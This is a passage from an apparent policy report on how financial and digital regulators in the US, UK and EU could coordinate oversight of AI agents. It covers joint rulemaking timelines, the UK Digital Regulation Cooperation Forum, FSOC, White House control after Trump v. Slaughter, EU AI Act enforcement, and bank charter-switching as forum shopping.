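The effects of the delay are harder to determine. Executives at three banks that failed in early 2023 had received about $130 million in stock awards since January 2021, and one of the banks paid bonuses on the day it failed. But the GAO found that pay at the failed banks was similar to pay at their peers. Incentives made up a median of 86% of pay at the failed banks and 83% at their peers. Supervisors could also raise concerns about pay without the rule, and between 2017 and 2022 they did so at eight large banks.

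Congress could avoid the same deadlock over AI agents by adding a fallback to any joint mandate. If the agencies missed the deadline, each would have to issue its own rule within a year. The rules might not match, but an agency that disliked the draft could no longer stop the others by doing nothing.

### The joint data standards

Nine agencies agreed on a rule and published it on June 25, 2026, but it does not yet require anything of any firm. The Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 ordered financial regulators to adopt common standards for the data that firms report to them. The U.S. Code's *Data standards* sets a deadline of December 23, 2024 for the final rule, which the agencies missed by about 18 months.

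The joint rule took effect on October 1, but the SEC's *Financial Data Transparency Act Joint Data Standards* (2026) explains that reporting requirements do not change until the agencies take further action. Seven of the nine agencies must now write their own rules, which must take effect within two years of the joint rule. The other two, the Treasury and the CFTC, may choose whether to write their own. The CFTC was not on Congress's original list. The Treasury added it in May 2024.

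Mayer Brown's *US Regulators Finalize Data Standards to Implement the Financial Data Transparency Act* (2026) reports that the agencies chose the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that identifies a company anywhere in the world. Congress had largely decided this by requiring a company identifier that was free to use. The agencies had also proposed a common code for financial instruments, but dropped it because commenters disagreed sharply about its costs and benefits. Their proposal would have written June 25, 2026 as 20260625, and derivatives firms objected that they already used the hyphenated form, 2026-06-25.

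The agencies agreed on joint standards partly because each remained free to depart from them. An agency can tailor the standards, use a different identifier or accept an expired company code. Nobody will know how consistent the data are across agencies until the separate rules come out.

### The request on portfolio margining

The SEC and the CFTC should have an easier task, since there are only two of them and their chairs had just signed an agreement to cooperate when the agencies requested comments on portfolio margining in June 2026. But CFTC and SEC's *Joint Request for Comment on Further Implementation of Portfolio Margining and Cross-Margining* (2026) mentions that they had already asked for comments on part of the same subject in 2020.

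Even with goodwill between the two agencies, the main obstacle is that they have different rules on how firms keep customers' money separate, how much customers must set aside as margin, and what happens when a firm goes bankrupt. If one account holds both shares and futures and the firm fails, someone has to decide which bankruptcy rules cover the account. ISDA (2026), a derivatives trade association, reports that it and the futures industry group FIA asked for certainty on insolvency and for a formal process for the agencies to review margining programs together.

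The agencies have moved faster on narrower questions by issuing separate but matching orders. In April 2026, both issued orders that together let customers offset Treasury securities against Treasury futures in a single account. This approach is a sensible model for an urgent problem with AI agents, because each agency acts under its own powers and neither has to wait for a complete joint rule.

The agencies' older work on single-stock futures is less encouraging. On October 22, 2020, they jointly lowered the margin requirement for these products from 20% to 15%, but the only US exchange still trading them had closed the month before. In June 2026 the agencies noted that no US exchange listed them.

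### How long joint rules take

The table adds the Volcker rule on banks' own trading and the rule defining a swap, both of which Dodd-Frank also required. Each count starts from the statute, except the vehicle rule's, which starts from the President's announcement.

| Rule | Agencies | Start | Final joint rule | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle standards** | 2 | May 2009 | May 2010 | 1.0 |
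| **Swap definition** | 2 | July 2010 | July 2012 | 2.0 |
| **Volcker rule** | 5 | July 2010 | December 2013 | 3.4 |
| **Data standards** | 9 | December 2022 | June 2026 | 3.5 |
| **Incentive pay** | 6 | July 2010 | None by March 2026 | More than 15 |

The rules written by two agencies were the quickest, but five cases are too few to establish a pattern, and portfolio margining, which also involves only two agencies, has been on the SEC and CFTC's joint agenda since 2020. Disagreement seems to matter at least as much as the number of agencies, since nine could agree on country codes sooner than six could agree on bankers' bonuses.

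All of these periods are long compared with the life of an AI product. President Biden signed the data standards law 23 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the time the joint rule came out, Robinhood's customers had been able to connect trading agents for a month, and by September the agents were inside the app. If the SEC and the CFTC began a joint rule on agents in January 2027, they would finish in 2028 or early 2029 at the pace of the two quickest cases, or in mid-2030 at the pace of the data standards. The rule would therefore have to work for products that nobody had designed when the agencies started writing it.

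### What courts do with a shared interpretation

When agencies write a rule together, they usually adopt a shared reading of the underlying statutes. Before *Loper Bright* (2024), many courts that would have deferred to a single agency's reading refused to defer when several agencies administered the same statute. That difference has largely disappeared because courts no longer have to defer in either case.

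An agency's view can still persuade a judge, especially if the agency formed it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. No view on AI agents can be that early, because Congress defined "broker" in 1934 and "adviser" in 1940. If the SEC and the CFTC jointly declared that the example agent's deployer needed a license from each of them, a judge would consider their reasons but would not have to accept their conclusion. A court similarly disregarded the two agencies' agreement on Ginnie Mae options in 1982.

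Agencies have more freedom to define a term when Congress has expressly told them to define it. In Dodd-Frank, Congress told the SEC and the CFTC to further define "swap", so a joint rule on which event contracts are swaps would probably be safer in court than a joint statement about who is a broker.

Courts also review whether an agency considered the evidence and explained its choice, and *Loper Bright* did not change that. Freeman and Rossi predicted in 2012 that judges would give weight to coordination that improved the analysis behind a decision, but not to agreement alone. This still seems right. A joint rule that drew on brokers' trading records and bank customers' complaints would be easier to defend than an SEC draft that the CFTC had merely signed.

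In a 2013 article, the law professor Catherine Sharkey proposed a more active role for judges. Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection* reproduces the abstract. Agencies that wanted courts to defer to them had a reason to divide a shared field into separate territories. Sharkey suggested that a court considering one agency's interpretation ask the other relevant agencies for their views, even if they were not parties to the case. If the agencies agreed, the court would have an especially good reason to defer.

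After *Loper Bright*, judges can no longer reward agencies with deference, but they can still ask agencies for their views. Suppose the SEC sues the deployer for acting as an unregistered broker, and the deployer replies that its software only passes on customers' instructions. The court could invite the CFTC to explain how it treats the same software when it sends orders for event contracts, and the CFPB to explain who authorizes the payments. The court might learn that a ruling for the SEC would disrupt the rules on payments, a problem neither party has reason to raise.

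Agreement among the agencies is weaker evidence if the White House told them all what to say. A brief written for one lawsuit also deserves less weight than a position an agency has held for years. Sharkey's idea is therefore most useful when the agencies disagree, because the judge then learns about the conflict before setting a precedent.

### What belongs in a joint rule on agents

A joint rule is worth the time it takes when different versions of a duty would defeat its purpose and the duty is likely to outlast today's products. Record keeping meets both conditions. The SEC requires brokers to keep records of customers' orders for three years, while the CFTC's general period is five. After four years, an investigator looking into the washing machine purchase might find the record of the event contract but not the record of the share sale. A joint rule could set one period and require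 each firm to record the same task number, so investigators could connect the sales, the transfer and the purchase to the customer's instruction.

Identification is also a good subject for a joint rule, though a harder one. The Legal Entity Identifier could identify the deployer, but it does not identify the agent or the version of the model behind it, and people not acting in business cannot get one. The agencies would need a new code for agents. The fight over a code for financial instruments suggests that they should choose something free and simple before companies invest in rival systems. Newsfile's *SEC, CFTC Seek Public Input on Data Reporting Frameworks* describes another joint request for comments, in which the two agencies have already raised the related question of standard identifiers in swap reporting.

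Stop controls let a firm or a customer halt an agent, but separate rules on them could do harm. Suppose the agent has already paid for the washing machine by card when the customer presses stop. If the bank then blocks the transfer meant to cover the card bill, the customer might have to pay interest. The regulators need to agree on which unfinished steps should go ahead, though their rules would not need to be identical. Two railroad agencies once wrote interlocking rules on safety plans for mergers, with each relying on the other for its own part. Similarly, the broker's regulator could require the broker to tell the bank about a stop, and the bank's regulator could set out what the bank does next.

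The deployer may have no license, so the rule would have to reach it through licensed firms. The SEC and the CFTC could forbid brokers and futures firms to take orders from an agent unless its deployer agreed by contract to keep logs, use the identifier and provide a stop control. Bank regulators could set the same condition for transfers. The FTC would not need to sign the rule, which would avoid the extra procedures that its ordinary consumer rules require. It could still sue a deployer for deception if the deployer falsely told customers that it met the standard.

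Other parts of oversight are poor candidates for joint rules. The agencies cannot use a joint rule to change who counts as a broker under the statute. The duties a firm owes its customers differ between shares, event contracts and bank accounts for reasons that predate AI agents, and merging them could take as long as the incentive pay rule. Tacit coordination between pricing agents is mainly a problem for competition authorities, and a recordkeeping rule for brokers would not help with it.

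Technical formats change too fast to be written into a joint rule. During work on the data standards, a commenter pointed out that federal rules cannot automatically adopt future versions of an outside standard. If a joint rule named this year's format for agent logs, the agencies would have to repeat the whole rulemaking procedure to replace it. The rule should require logs that are complete, searchable and hard to alter, and the agencies can recommend a format in joint guidance that they update every year.

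## Coordinating through a standing forum or a central authority

Joint rules take years to write, and the agencies have little reason to keep meeting once a rule is issued. A standing body can keep regulators in contact between rules and deal with a new product as it appears. The UK relies on a voluntary forum. The United States has a council of financial regulators, and the White House now has much more control over the agencies. The EU's AI Act assigns each authority its role by statute.

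| | Who takes part | Power over a regulator that disagrees | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum** | Four regulators | None | Core team of 16 in 2025 |
| **US Financial Stability Oversight Council** | Ten voting members, nine of them heads of federal agencies | Can set aside a CFPB rule; otherwise mostly recommends | Fees on large financial companies |
| **White House direction** | The President, the budget office and the agencies | Can hold back a major rule; the President can dismiss most agency heads | Existing White House staff |
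| **EU AI Act** | National authorities, financial supervisors and the EU's AI Office | The statute decides who enforces what | 125 staff at the AI Office in late 2025, plus national staff |

### The UK forum and its advice service

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020, and the FCA became a full member the next year. No statute created it. DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) describes a voluntary forum with its own terms of reference, a chief executive and a small core team. The regulators' chief executives take turns as chair. DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025) tells respondents that they are sending information to all four regulators, because the forum is "not a standalone legal entity".

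Much of the forum's work is shared research, which the forum estimates saved each regulator about £200,000 on AI alone in 2024/25. Its most ambitious project was the AI and Digital Hub, an advice service that ran for a year from April 2024 with government funding. A company whose product fell under at least two of the regulators could submit a question and get a single joint answer. One regulator led the drafting, and every regulator involved had to approve the text. The advice was free, informal and not binding.

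According to DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the Hub received 30 applications, answered nine in full and partially helped 11 more. The target was eight weeks, but answers took 93 to 169 days. At that pace, a company that applied when Robinhood opened its platform to agents in May 2026 might still have been waiting when Robinhood built agents into its app in September.

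The pilot cost £1.27 million, or about £63,000 for each company it helped. That average is a harsh measure of a first attempt, since the total includes setup, marketing and an evaluation, and other companies could read the eight anonymized case studies. The companies that got advice valued it, and one said that it would otherwise have launched in the UK without knowing the rules. But some of the delay came from the pilot's design, because the four regulators had different procedures for approving advice and different views on how much risk to take. The DRCF concedes that its answers were not yet fully cohesive.

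The independent evaluators recommended keeping the Hub, expanding it modestly and adding some short projects on particular themes. In October 2025 the DRCF launched a Thematic Innovation Hub, with AI agents as its first subject.

### From a call for views to a letter to ministers

The forum began its work on agents by asking companies, academics and civil society groups what problems they faced. It warned them that it did not plan to answer their questions with advice or guidance.

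One reply came from UK Finance, which represents about 300 banks and other financial firms. Its *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) lists many points on which members found the law unclear. They did not know who would be liable if an agent's decision lost a customer money, or how much human oversight the law requires of a system designed to work without it. UK banks must refund many victims of payment scams unless the customer was grossly negligent, and members could not tell whether using an agent would affect that test.

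Even so, UK Finance asked regulators to discuss how existing rules apply rather than issue new guidance. This suits banks, which can learn what supervisors expect without taking on a new duty, but customers cannot rely on a private discussion in a dispute. UK Finance also wanted regulators to set expectations for technology companies, because banks struggle to get enough information from their AI suppliers.

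Companies that attended the forum's events asked for more specific measures, according to DRCF (2026). These included common standards for the customer's whole journey, duties that depend on how much autonomy an agent has, and tiers of liability. The companies also suggested that an agent's authority should expire when its task ends, so an agent told to find a mortgage would lose its permission to act once the customer had one.

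The forum's published work became firmer over the following year. Its March 2026 paper, which used a retailer's assistant to illustrate the four mandates, carries a notice that it does not indicate any member's policy. In April the forum published its plan for 2026/27 (DRCF, 2026), which added research on consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the regulatory measures for managing them. On June 30 it asked for evidence on both subjects. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports deadlines of July 3 for evidence on consumers' attitudes and September 2 for evidence on the measures.

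The joint statement on personal agents followed on October 30, and the letter to the Chancellor and three other ministers on November 16. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes the letter's complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Loosemore, who helped found the UK's Government Digital Service, thinks ministers should be equally direct about agents that use public services for citizens. As far as he knew, no senior figure in government had published a position on that.

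### What the forum cannot decide

The forum can invite a developer to talk, but it cannot demand documents or refuse a license. Each regulator would have to use its own powers to do either, and the FCA's licensing power may not cover a developer that offers no regulated financial service.

Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, points out that the forum also has no power to break a deadlock between its members. One goal in DRCF's early workplan is to resolve tensions between the four regimes, but the forum can pursue it only by persuasion. It cannot choose which regulator leads on an agent when two want the role, or make a regulator act if none does. It also cannot promise a company that all four will treat a product as lawful.

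The forum's membership is another limit. The Bank of England, which supervises the soundness of UK banks through its Prudential Regulation Authority, is not a member. If AI agents began moving deposits quickly between UK banks, the forum would have to bring in the most important regulator for this problem from outside.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act, after a crisis in which no agency was responsible for the financial system as a whole. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. The other voting members are the heads of the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC, the SEC, the CFTC, the CFPB and the credit union and housing finance regulators, along with an insurance expert. Three state officials attend without a vote. The FTC has no seat, although it has the clearest authority of any federal agency over the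 example agent's deployer.

The council has a procedure that seems well suited to disputes about AI agents. If two member agencies disagree about which has authority over a financial firm, activity or product, and cannot settle it in good faith, either may ask the council to step in. A recommendation needs the agreement of two-thirds of the council, and it does not bind either agency.

The council has somewhat stronger power over activities. It can recommend stricter standards for a risky financial activity, and the responsible regulator must adopt them, adopt similar ones, or explain within 90 days why it will not. If agents made deposits less stable, the council could recommend that bank regulators set standards for accounts connected to outside software.

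The council can also place a nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's failure or activities could threaten US financial stability. This requires a two-thirds vote that includes the Treasury Secretary's. It applies only to companies that get at least 85% of their revenue from financial activities or hold at least 85% of their assets in them. The developer of a general-purpose model would be well below both thresholds.

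In 2013 and 2014 the council placed AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife under supervision. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge threw out the decision to supervise it. The council had released the other three companies by October 2018. In its first 15 years, the council never used its power to set aside a CFPB rule.

The council has had more success with pressure. In August 2012 the SEC's chair gave up on new rules for money market funds because a majority of the commissioners would not support them. The council published its own proposed recommendations that November, and the SEC adopted a rule in 2014. The council had not ordered the SEC to act, but commissioners who did nothing would have had to explain why. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the council would form a working group on AI, which could apply the same kind of pressure if it found a specific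 problem.

### White House control of the regulators

Presidents generally exempted independent agencies such as the SEC from the White House review that other agencies' rules go through, until President Trump ended that exemption by executive order on February 18, 2025. Independent agencies must now send significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the President's budget office, before publishing them. A rule counts as significant if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, for example, or would seriously conflict with another agency's plans. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks. It forbids officials to take a legal position that contradicts the President's or the attorney general's.

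Suppose the SEC drafts its rule on share orders from agents, and the CFTC worries about trades that stop halfway. Without a new statute, the White House office can send the draft to the CFTC, collect its objections and return the rule to the SEC for changes. However, the review covers only rules, and regulators respond to a faulty agent mostly through inspections, requests for records and lawsuits.

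The Supreme Court then strengthened the President's position. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, although the law allowed dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning. The Constitution gives executive power to the President, and the FTC exercises that power when it writes rules, decides cases and sues companies. The President must therefore be able to remove its commissioners at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent for independent commissions. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause removal protection for Federal Reserve governors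 because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition".

The ruling directly covers only the FTC. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), it lets the President dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The Congressional Research Service more cautiously describes the remaining protections as precarious. Protection at the SEC and the CFTC was already weak, because their statutes do not expressly limit removal and courts had only assumed that SEC commissioners were protected. That assumption seems unlikely to survive, since both commissions write rules and bring cases, as the FTC does.

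None of this changes the agencies' mandates. The President can tell the SEC and the CFTC to agree on a boundary for event contracts, but a court can still reject that boundary, as one did in the 1982 case on Ginnie Mae options.

The same limit applies to the AI task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026. The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead this "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, but only Congress could give the task force authority over brokers, exchanges or banks. Without that authority, it is not one of a deployer's regulators and could influence markets only by advising the President or the agencies.

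### Speed against independence

Central direction can end the kind of delay that ruined the incentive pay rule. A President can set a deadline, name a lead regulator and dismiss a chair who refuses to cooperate. The 2010 vehicle rule took only a year, partly because the President wanted it. But the Federal Reserve was one of the two agencies that held out on incentive pay in 2024, and its governors are still protected from dismissal. A President could now force the SEC to join a rule on AI agents, but not the Federal Reserve.

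The President can also use the same power to stop or reverse a rule, and it makes enforcement harder to trust. The companies that develop agents are large and have access to the White House. If the FTC dropped its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, or pursued one company much harder than the other, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the evidence or the President's preference was the reason. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* predicts that the ruling will strengthen Trump's efforts to control the agencies that regulate banks and the stock market. The outlet is a persistent critic of Trump, but its prediction follows fairly directly from the Court's decision.

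Independent commissions also had members from both parties, who could publish dissents useful to companies and courts as well as to politicians. Andrew Ferguson's 2024 dissent in the Rytr case showed AI developers how FTC policy might change, and the policy did change once he was chair. By October 2026 the SEC had two members, both Republicans, so no Democratic commissioner could publish a dissent.

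The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could try to restore some of this by requiring a minimum number of members before a commission acts, or a vote large enough to need support from the minority party. It warns that such rules might slow an agency down or stop it altogether. The SEC had no minority members in late 2026, so a rule requiring a minority member's vote would have prevented it from acting.

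For AI agents, a central authority's speed is most valuable when regulators have to agree on a deadline or on who moves first, while their independence matters most when they decide whether to sue a particular company. A White House that wanted both could publish written instructions on deadlines and on which regulator leads. It could also stay out of individual cases, though after *Slaughter* that would be mostly its own choice.

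### How the EU AI Act assigns enforcement

The EU's AI Act divided the work in advance. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale are safe and lawful, enforce most of the rules on AI systems. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the kind that most agents run on. When a bank or other regulated financial firm uses a high-risk AI system directly in a financial service, its national financial supervisor normally takes the market surveillance authority's place. A country may choose a different authority if it ensures that this authority and the financial supervisor coordinate.

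Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. In finance, these include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, but not systems that trade shares or move cash. A financial supervisor would therefore usually oversee a trading agent under MiFID II and other financial laws. The supervisor's role under the AI Act would matter mainly if the agent also assessed the customer for a loan.

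In June 2026 the EU's member states gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, report that the package delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also moved oversight of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the AI Office now enforces the rules on both. The office still needs national authorities when a company refuses to cooperate and enforcement requires physical coercion, such as forcing entry to its offices.

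Who oversees an agent can therefore depend on who made its model. Suppose a developer sells a shopping agent that runs on its own model, and a Dutch retailer builds a nearly identical agent on the same model. The AI Office oversees the model and the developer's agent, but a Dutch authority oversees the retailer's agent. If a model update makes both agents buy the wrong goods, the Dutch authority may have the retailer's complaints while the AI Office has the developer's test results, and neither can explain the failure alone.

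### Why agents strain the division

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes that an AI system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a distinct role. Agents fit these assumptions poorly because their tools and permissions can change after launch.

Classification is difficult for the same reason. The Act sorts many systems by their intended purpose, but an agent may have dozens. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The Act was still a draft then, so the figure may be out of date. But the study was not specifically about agents, which are probably harder to classify than most systems.

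Incident reports may also fail to reach the right authority. A company must report a serious incident once it can establish a causal link to its system or model. When components from several companies contribute to an agent's failure, each company can reasonably doubt that its own component was responsible. The business that runs the agent is closest to the harm, but the Act requires less of it than of the company that built the system.

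These are mostly predictions from the text of the Act. The high-risk duties had not started by December 2026, so there was no record of how authorities enforce them against agents. The evidence on staffing is more concrete, and staffing matters because a clear division of work is of limited use if the responsible authority cannot hire people who understand the product. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units with many other tasks. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 200 people to implement the Act, half of them in the safety unit. The office pays senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, while the UK's AI Security Institute, also a public body, pays between $126,000 and $175,000.

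### The duty to consult in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*

Even when a statute assigns every role, an authority may need to interpret a law that another authority enforces. In 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other websites without their consent. It argued that Facebook had abused its dominant position, partly by breaching the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The company, now called Meta, replied that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken that law.

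The EU's Court of Justice ruled in July 2023 that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse of dominance. But the EU treaties require public authorities to cooperate sincerely, and the Court based a procedure on that duty.

1. The competition authority checks whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same conduct or something similar. If so, it may not contradict that ruling, though it can reach its own conclusions under competition law.
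2. If it is unsure what the ruling means, or a data protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority. It must also do so if nobody is investigating but it suspects a breach.
3. The data protection authority must reply within a reasonable time, with information, an objection or notice of its own plans.
4. If no reply comes within a reasonable time, or the data protection authority does not object, the competition authority may continue.

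The last step lets the authority that asked proceed if it gets no reply within a reasonable time, which a concurrence requirement would not allow. The weak point is that the Court did not define a reasonable time. It can also be unclear whom to ask, because the GDPR gives one country's authority the lead on companies that operate across borders. The Bundeskartellamt had contacted two German authorities and the Irish one, and none objected.

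The ruling concerns competition authorities and the GDPR, but it rests on a general treaty duty. A financial supervisor that wanted to penalize a bank because its agent misused customers' data would be wise to follow the same steps. The supervisor should not expect a quick result, since Meta withdrew its last appeal in October 2024, more than five years after the original order.

### The same dispute under each design

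UK and EU law already require banks to accept payment instructions from licensed companies acting for a customer. If big banks there copied the large US banks' ban on outside agents that move money, any dispute between bank supervisors and competition authorities would therefore mainly concern agents from companies without a license.

In the UK, the CMA and the FCA could discuss the ban through the forum and invite the Bank of England to take part. They might publish a joint statement within months. If they disagreed, the CMA could still open a market investigation, and the banks would have to follow whichever legal order came first while the dispute continued.

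In the United States, the Financial Stability Oversight Council could take up the ban quickly, but neither the FTC nor the Justice Department has a vote, so competition would have no obvious advocate there. The White House could hear both sides and decide within days, but every large bank would know to lobby it, and customers who wanted better interest rates would have no comparable access.

The AI Act would contribute little in the EU, because the ban is a decision by banks rather than a fault in an AI system. The authorities would rely on payment and competition law, and the duty of sincere cooperation would push them to consult each other. Consultation would be slower than a decision by the White House, but a court could check whether it had taken place.

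UK regulators could adopt the most useful part of this without waiting for Parliament. The forum's members could agree in their terms of reference that a regulator planning to act on an agent must tell the others, and that any member that does not object within 20 working days will not hold up the decision later. This would prevent delay when one regulator is ready to act and another has not replied. It would not settle a real conflict between the CMA and the Bank of England, but such conflicts are less common.

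## Detecting and limiting forum shopping

Forum shopping is when a firm chooses its structure, product or location to get the regulator it prefers. A firm may do this to avoid one regulator even when regulators coordinate well. Most forum shopping is legal, and some of it harms nobody. *Does Your Bank's Charter Align With Its Strategy?* (Alix, 2026) reports that more US banks were considering a change of charter, the license that determines who supervises them. Their reasons included planned mergers and expansion into new markets.

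A firm's switch to a new regulator does not harm depositors if they are as safe as they were under the old one. The switch is a problem when the firm makes it because it expects the new regulator to allow something harmful that the old one would have stopped. Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to ask whether a customer who buys the same product after the move has lost a safeguard.

### What firms and regulators gain

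A firm may switch regulators to get cheaper compliance, fewer inspections or permission to sell a product that its present regulator dislikes. Regulators may also want to attract and keep firms for the fees they pay. Bank fees fund most of the work of the OCC and many state banking departments, so a regulator loses revenue when a large bank leaves. Rosen (2005), in *Switching primary federal regulators*, gives two examples. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter after a merger in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue.

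The SEC and the CFTC have less to gain in fees, because Congress sets their budgets. But a wider jurisdiction gives an agency more influence and its chair a better argument for a larger budget the next year.

Competition between regulators can also do some good. Officials are blamed when a new product fails and get little credit when it succeeds, so a regulator without rivals may reject too many products. Rosen (2003), in *Is Three a Crowd?*, found evidence that switching regulators lets banks escape examiners who want a "quiet life" and therefore discourage anything that would make work for them.

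### Federal and state bank examiners

Regulators are hard to compare when firms choose between them, because a regulator that gives good ratings may simply attract sound firms. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by studying state-chartered US banks. By law, most of those in good condition have alternated between federal and state examiners since the mid-1990s, usually every 12 or 18 months. A bank cannot choose which examiners it gets in a bad year, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank.

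Examiners give each bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. In ratings from 1996 to 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. For downgrades to 3 or worse, the federal share was 69%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, which partly reversed the federal downgrades. The gap was widest in the management rating, where examiners have the most discretion.

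Other results suggest that the tougher federal examiners were often right, although toughness does not guarantee accuracy. States with relatively lenient examiners had more bank failures, and a bank was more likely to fail later if its federal and state ratings were far apart. State examiners were more lenient where unemployment was high and where their departments lacked money and staff. The researchers found no support for the theory that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

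American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that state regulators objected to some of the data and to the fact that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System. That connection is relevant, but FDIC examiners, who do not work for the Federal Reserve, also made 60% of the downgrades at the banks they shared with the states.

### What happens after a bank switches

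The banks in that study could not choose their examiners, so it provides little evidence about whether banks seek out leniency. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) examines banks that did choose. A bank that moves between a national and a state charter gets an entirely new set of supervisors. Among national banks rated 3, about one-third of those that kept their charter had a better rating after the next examination, compared with two-thirds of those that switched.

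That comparison could mislead, because regulators are supposed to turn away troubled banks, so those that manage to switch may be sounder. Rezende therefore used supervisory fees as an instrument, a factor that affects whether a bank switches but does not directly affect its rating. Fees depend largely on a bank's size, and some schedules have steps. New York's fees, for example, jump when a bank reaches $50 million in assets, which gives a bank just above that line a reason to leave that is unrelated to its soundness. Using this method, Rezende estimated that the chance of a poor rating (3, 4 or 5) fell from 12–14% to almost zero after a switch.

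"Almost zero" is probably too strong. A simpler model without the instrument gave a chance of 4% or 5%, and Rezende attributes most of the difference to the mathematical form of the models. Even the smaller improvement is large. Banks also gained from switching in both directions, whereas only those leaving the OCC should have gained if state regulators were merely softer.

A new regulator can be too generous without intending to be. Silverton Bank moved from the Federal Reserve to the OCC in August 2007 and kept its rating of 2, although OCC examiners had noticed significant weaknesses. The OCC did not finish a full examination until June 2008, 17 months after the Federal Reserve's last one, and then downgraded the bank to 5. Colonial Bank's last move, from the OCC to a state charter in 2008, looks more deliberate. The OCC was preparing to downgrade the bank and believed that was why it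 left. Both banks failed in 2009.

Rezende also compared banks with the same ratings. Those that had switched regulators in the previous four years were 173% more likely to fail in a given year (0.74% versus 0.27%). This is a reason to trust a good rating less if the bank has recently switched, though it does not prove that switching causes failure.

Rosen's 2005 study was more favorable to switching. It covered 2,298 switches between 1977 and 2003, about a third of which followed mergers. Among the other banks, return on assets rose by 0.09 percentage points, about a tenth of the average return, between the year before a switch and five years after it. All of this gain came from switches after 1991. Rosen predicted that 1.82% of switching banks would fail within five years, and 1.46% did, a difference that could be due to chance.

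The two studies have different findings partly because they cover different years. Rosen's failure data end in 2004, while Rezende's continue through the financial crisis to 2012. Rosen found that banks that switched after 1991 failed more often than other banks with similar profits and risks, but attributed this to the rise in their profits after the switch. Rosen also notes that Whalen (2002) found lower returns and higher risk at banks that changed charters. Both main findings could be correct, since most switches may be good business while a few let weak banks avoid a bad rating.

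### Countrywide's move

Documents can sometimes reveal what a firm's managers were thinking, which statistics cannot. In 2006 Countrywide, the largest US mortgage lender, decided to leave the Federal Reserve and the OCC for the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings institutions. The move involved $88.9 billion in assets, and American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) called it a win for the OTS. Countrywide said publicly that it wanted a single regulator with a focus on housing.

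The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the 2008 crisis, found other reasons. A Countrywide briefing paper described OTS regulation of holding companies as "not as intrusive" as the Federal Reserve's. Angelo Mozilo, the chief executive, wrote to colleagues that the Federal Reserve seemed troubled by "pay options" but the OTS did not. Pay options were loans that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew, and they were a major source of Countrywide's profits. The OCC's top examiner at the company recalled that its leaders thought the OCC's position on property appraisals would be "killing the business".

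The OTS had also been looking for firms to supervise. Under a new director, it had begun an "outreach effort" to promote the benefits of its supervision. It approved Countrywide's application in March 2007. Bank of America bought Countrywide, which was struggling, in 2008, and Congress later abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the government had let firms pick their regulators in "a race to the weakest supervisor". That describes Countrywide well, but the company made many of its risky loans before it switched regulators, so the switch cannot explain all of the damage.

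### The lead authority under the GDPR

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that handles personal data across borders deals mainly with one lead authority, and the company's internal organization determines which one. The lead is the authority in the country of the company's main establishment, which is normally its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how the company uses the data, and can implement those decisions, that office counts instead. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority and must deal with each national authority.

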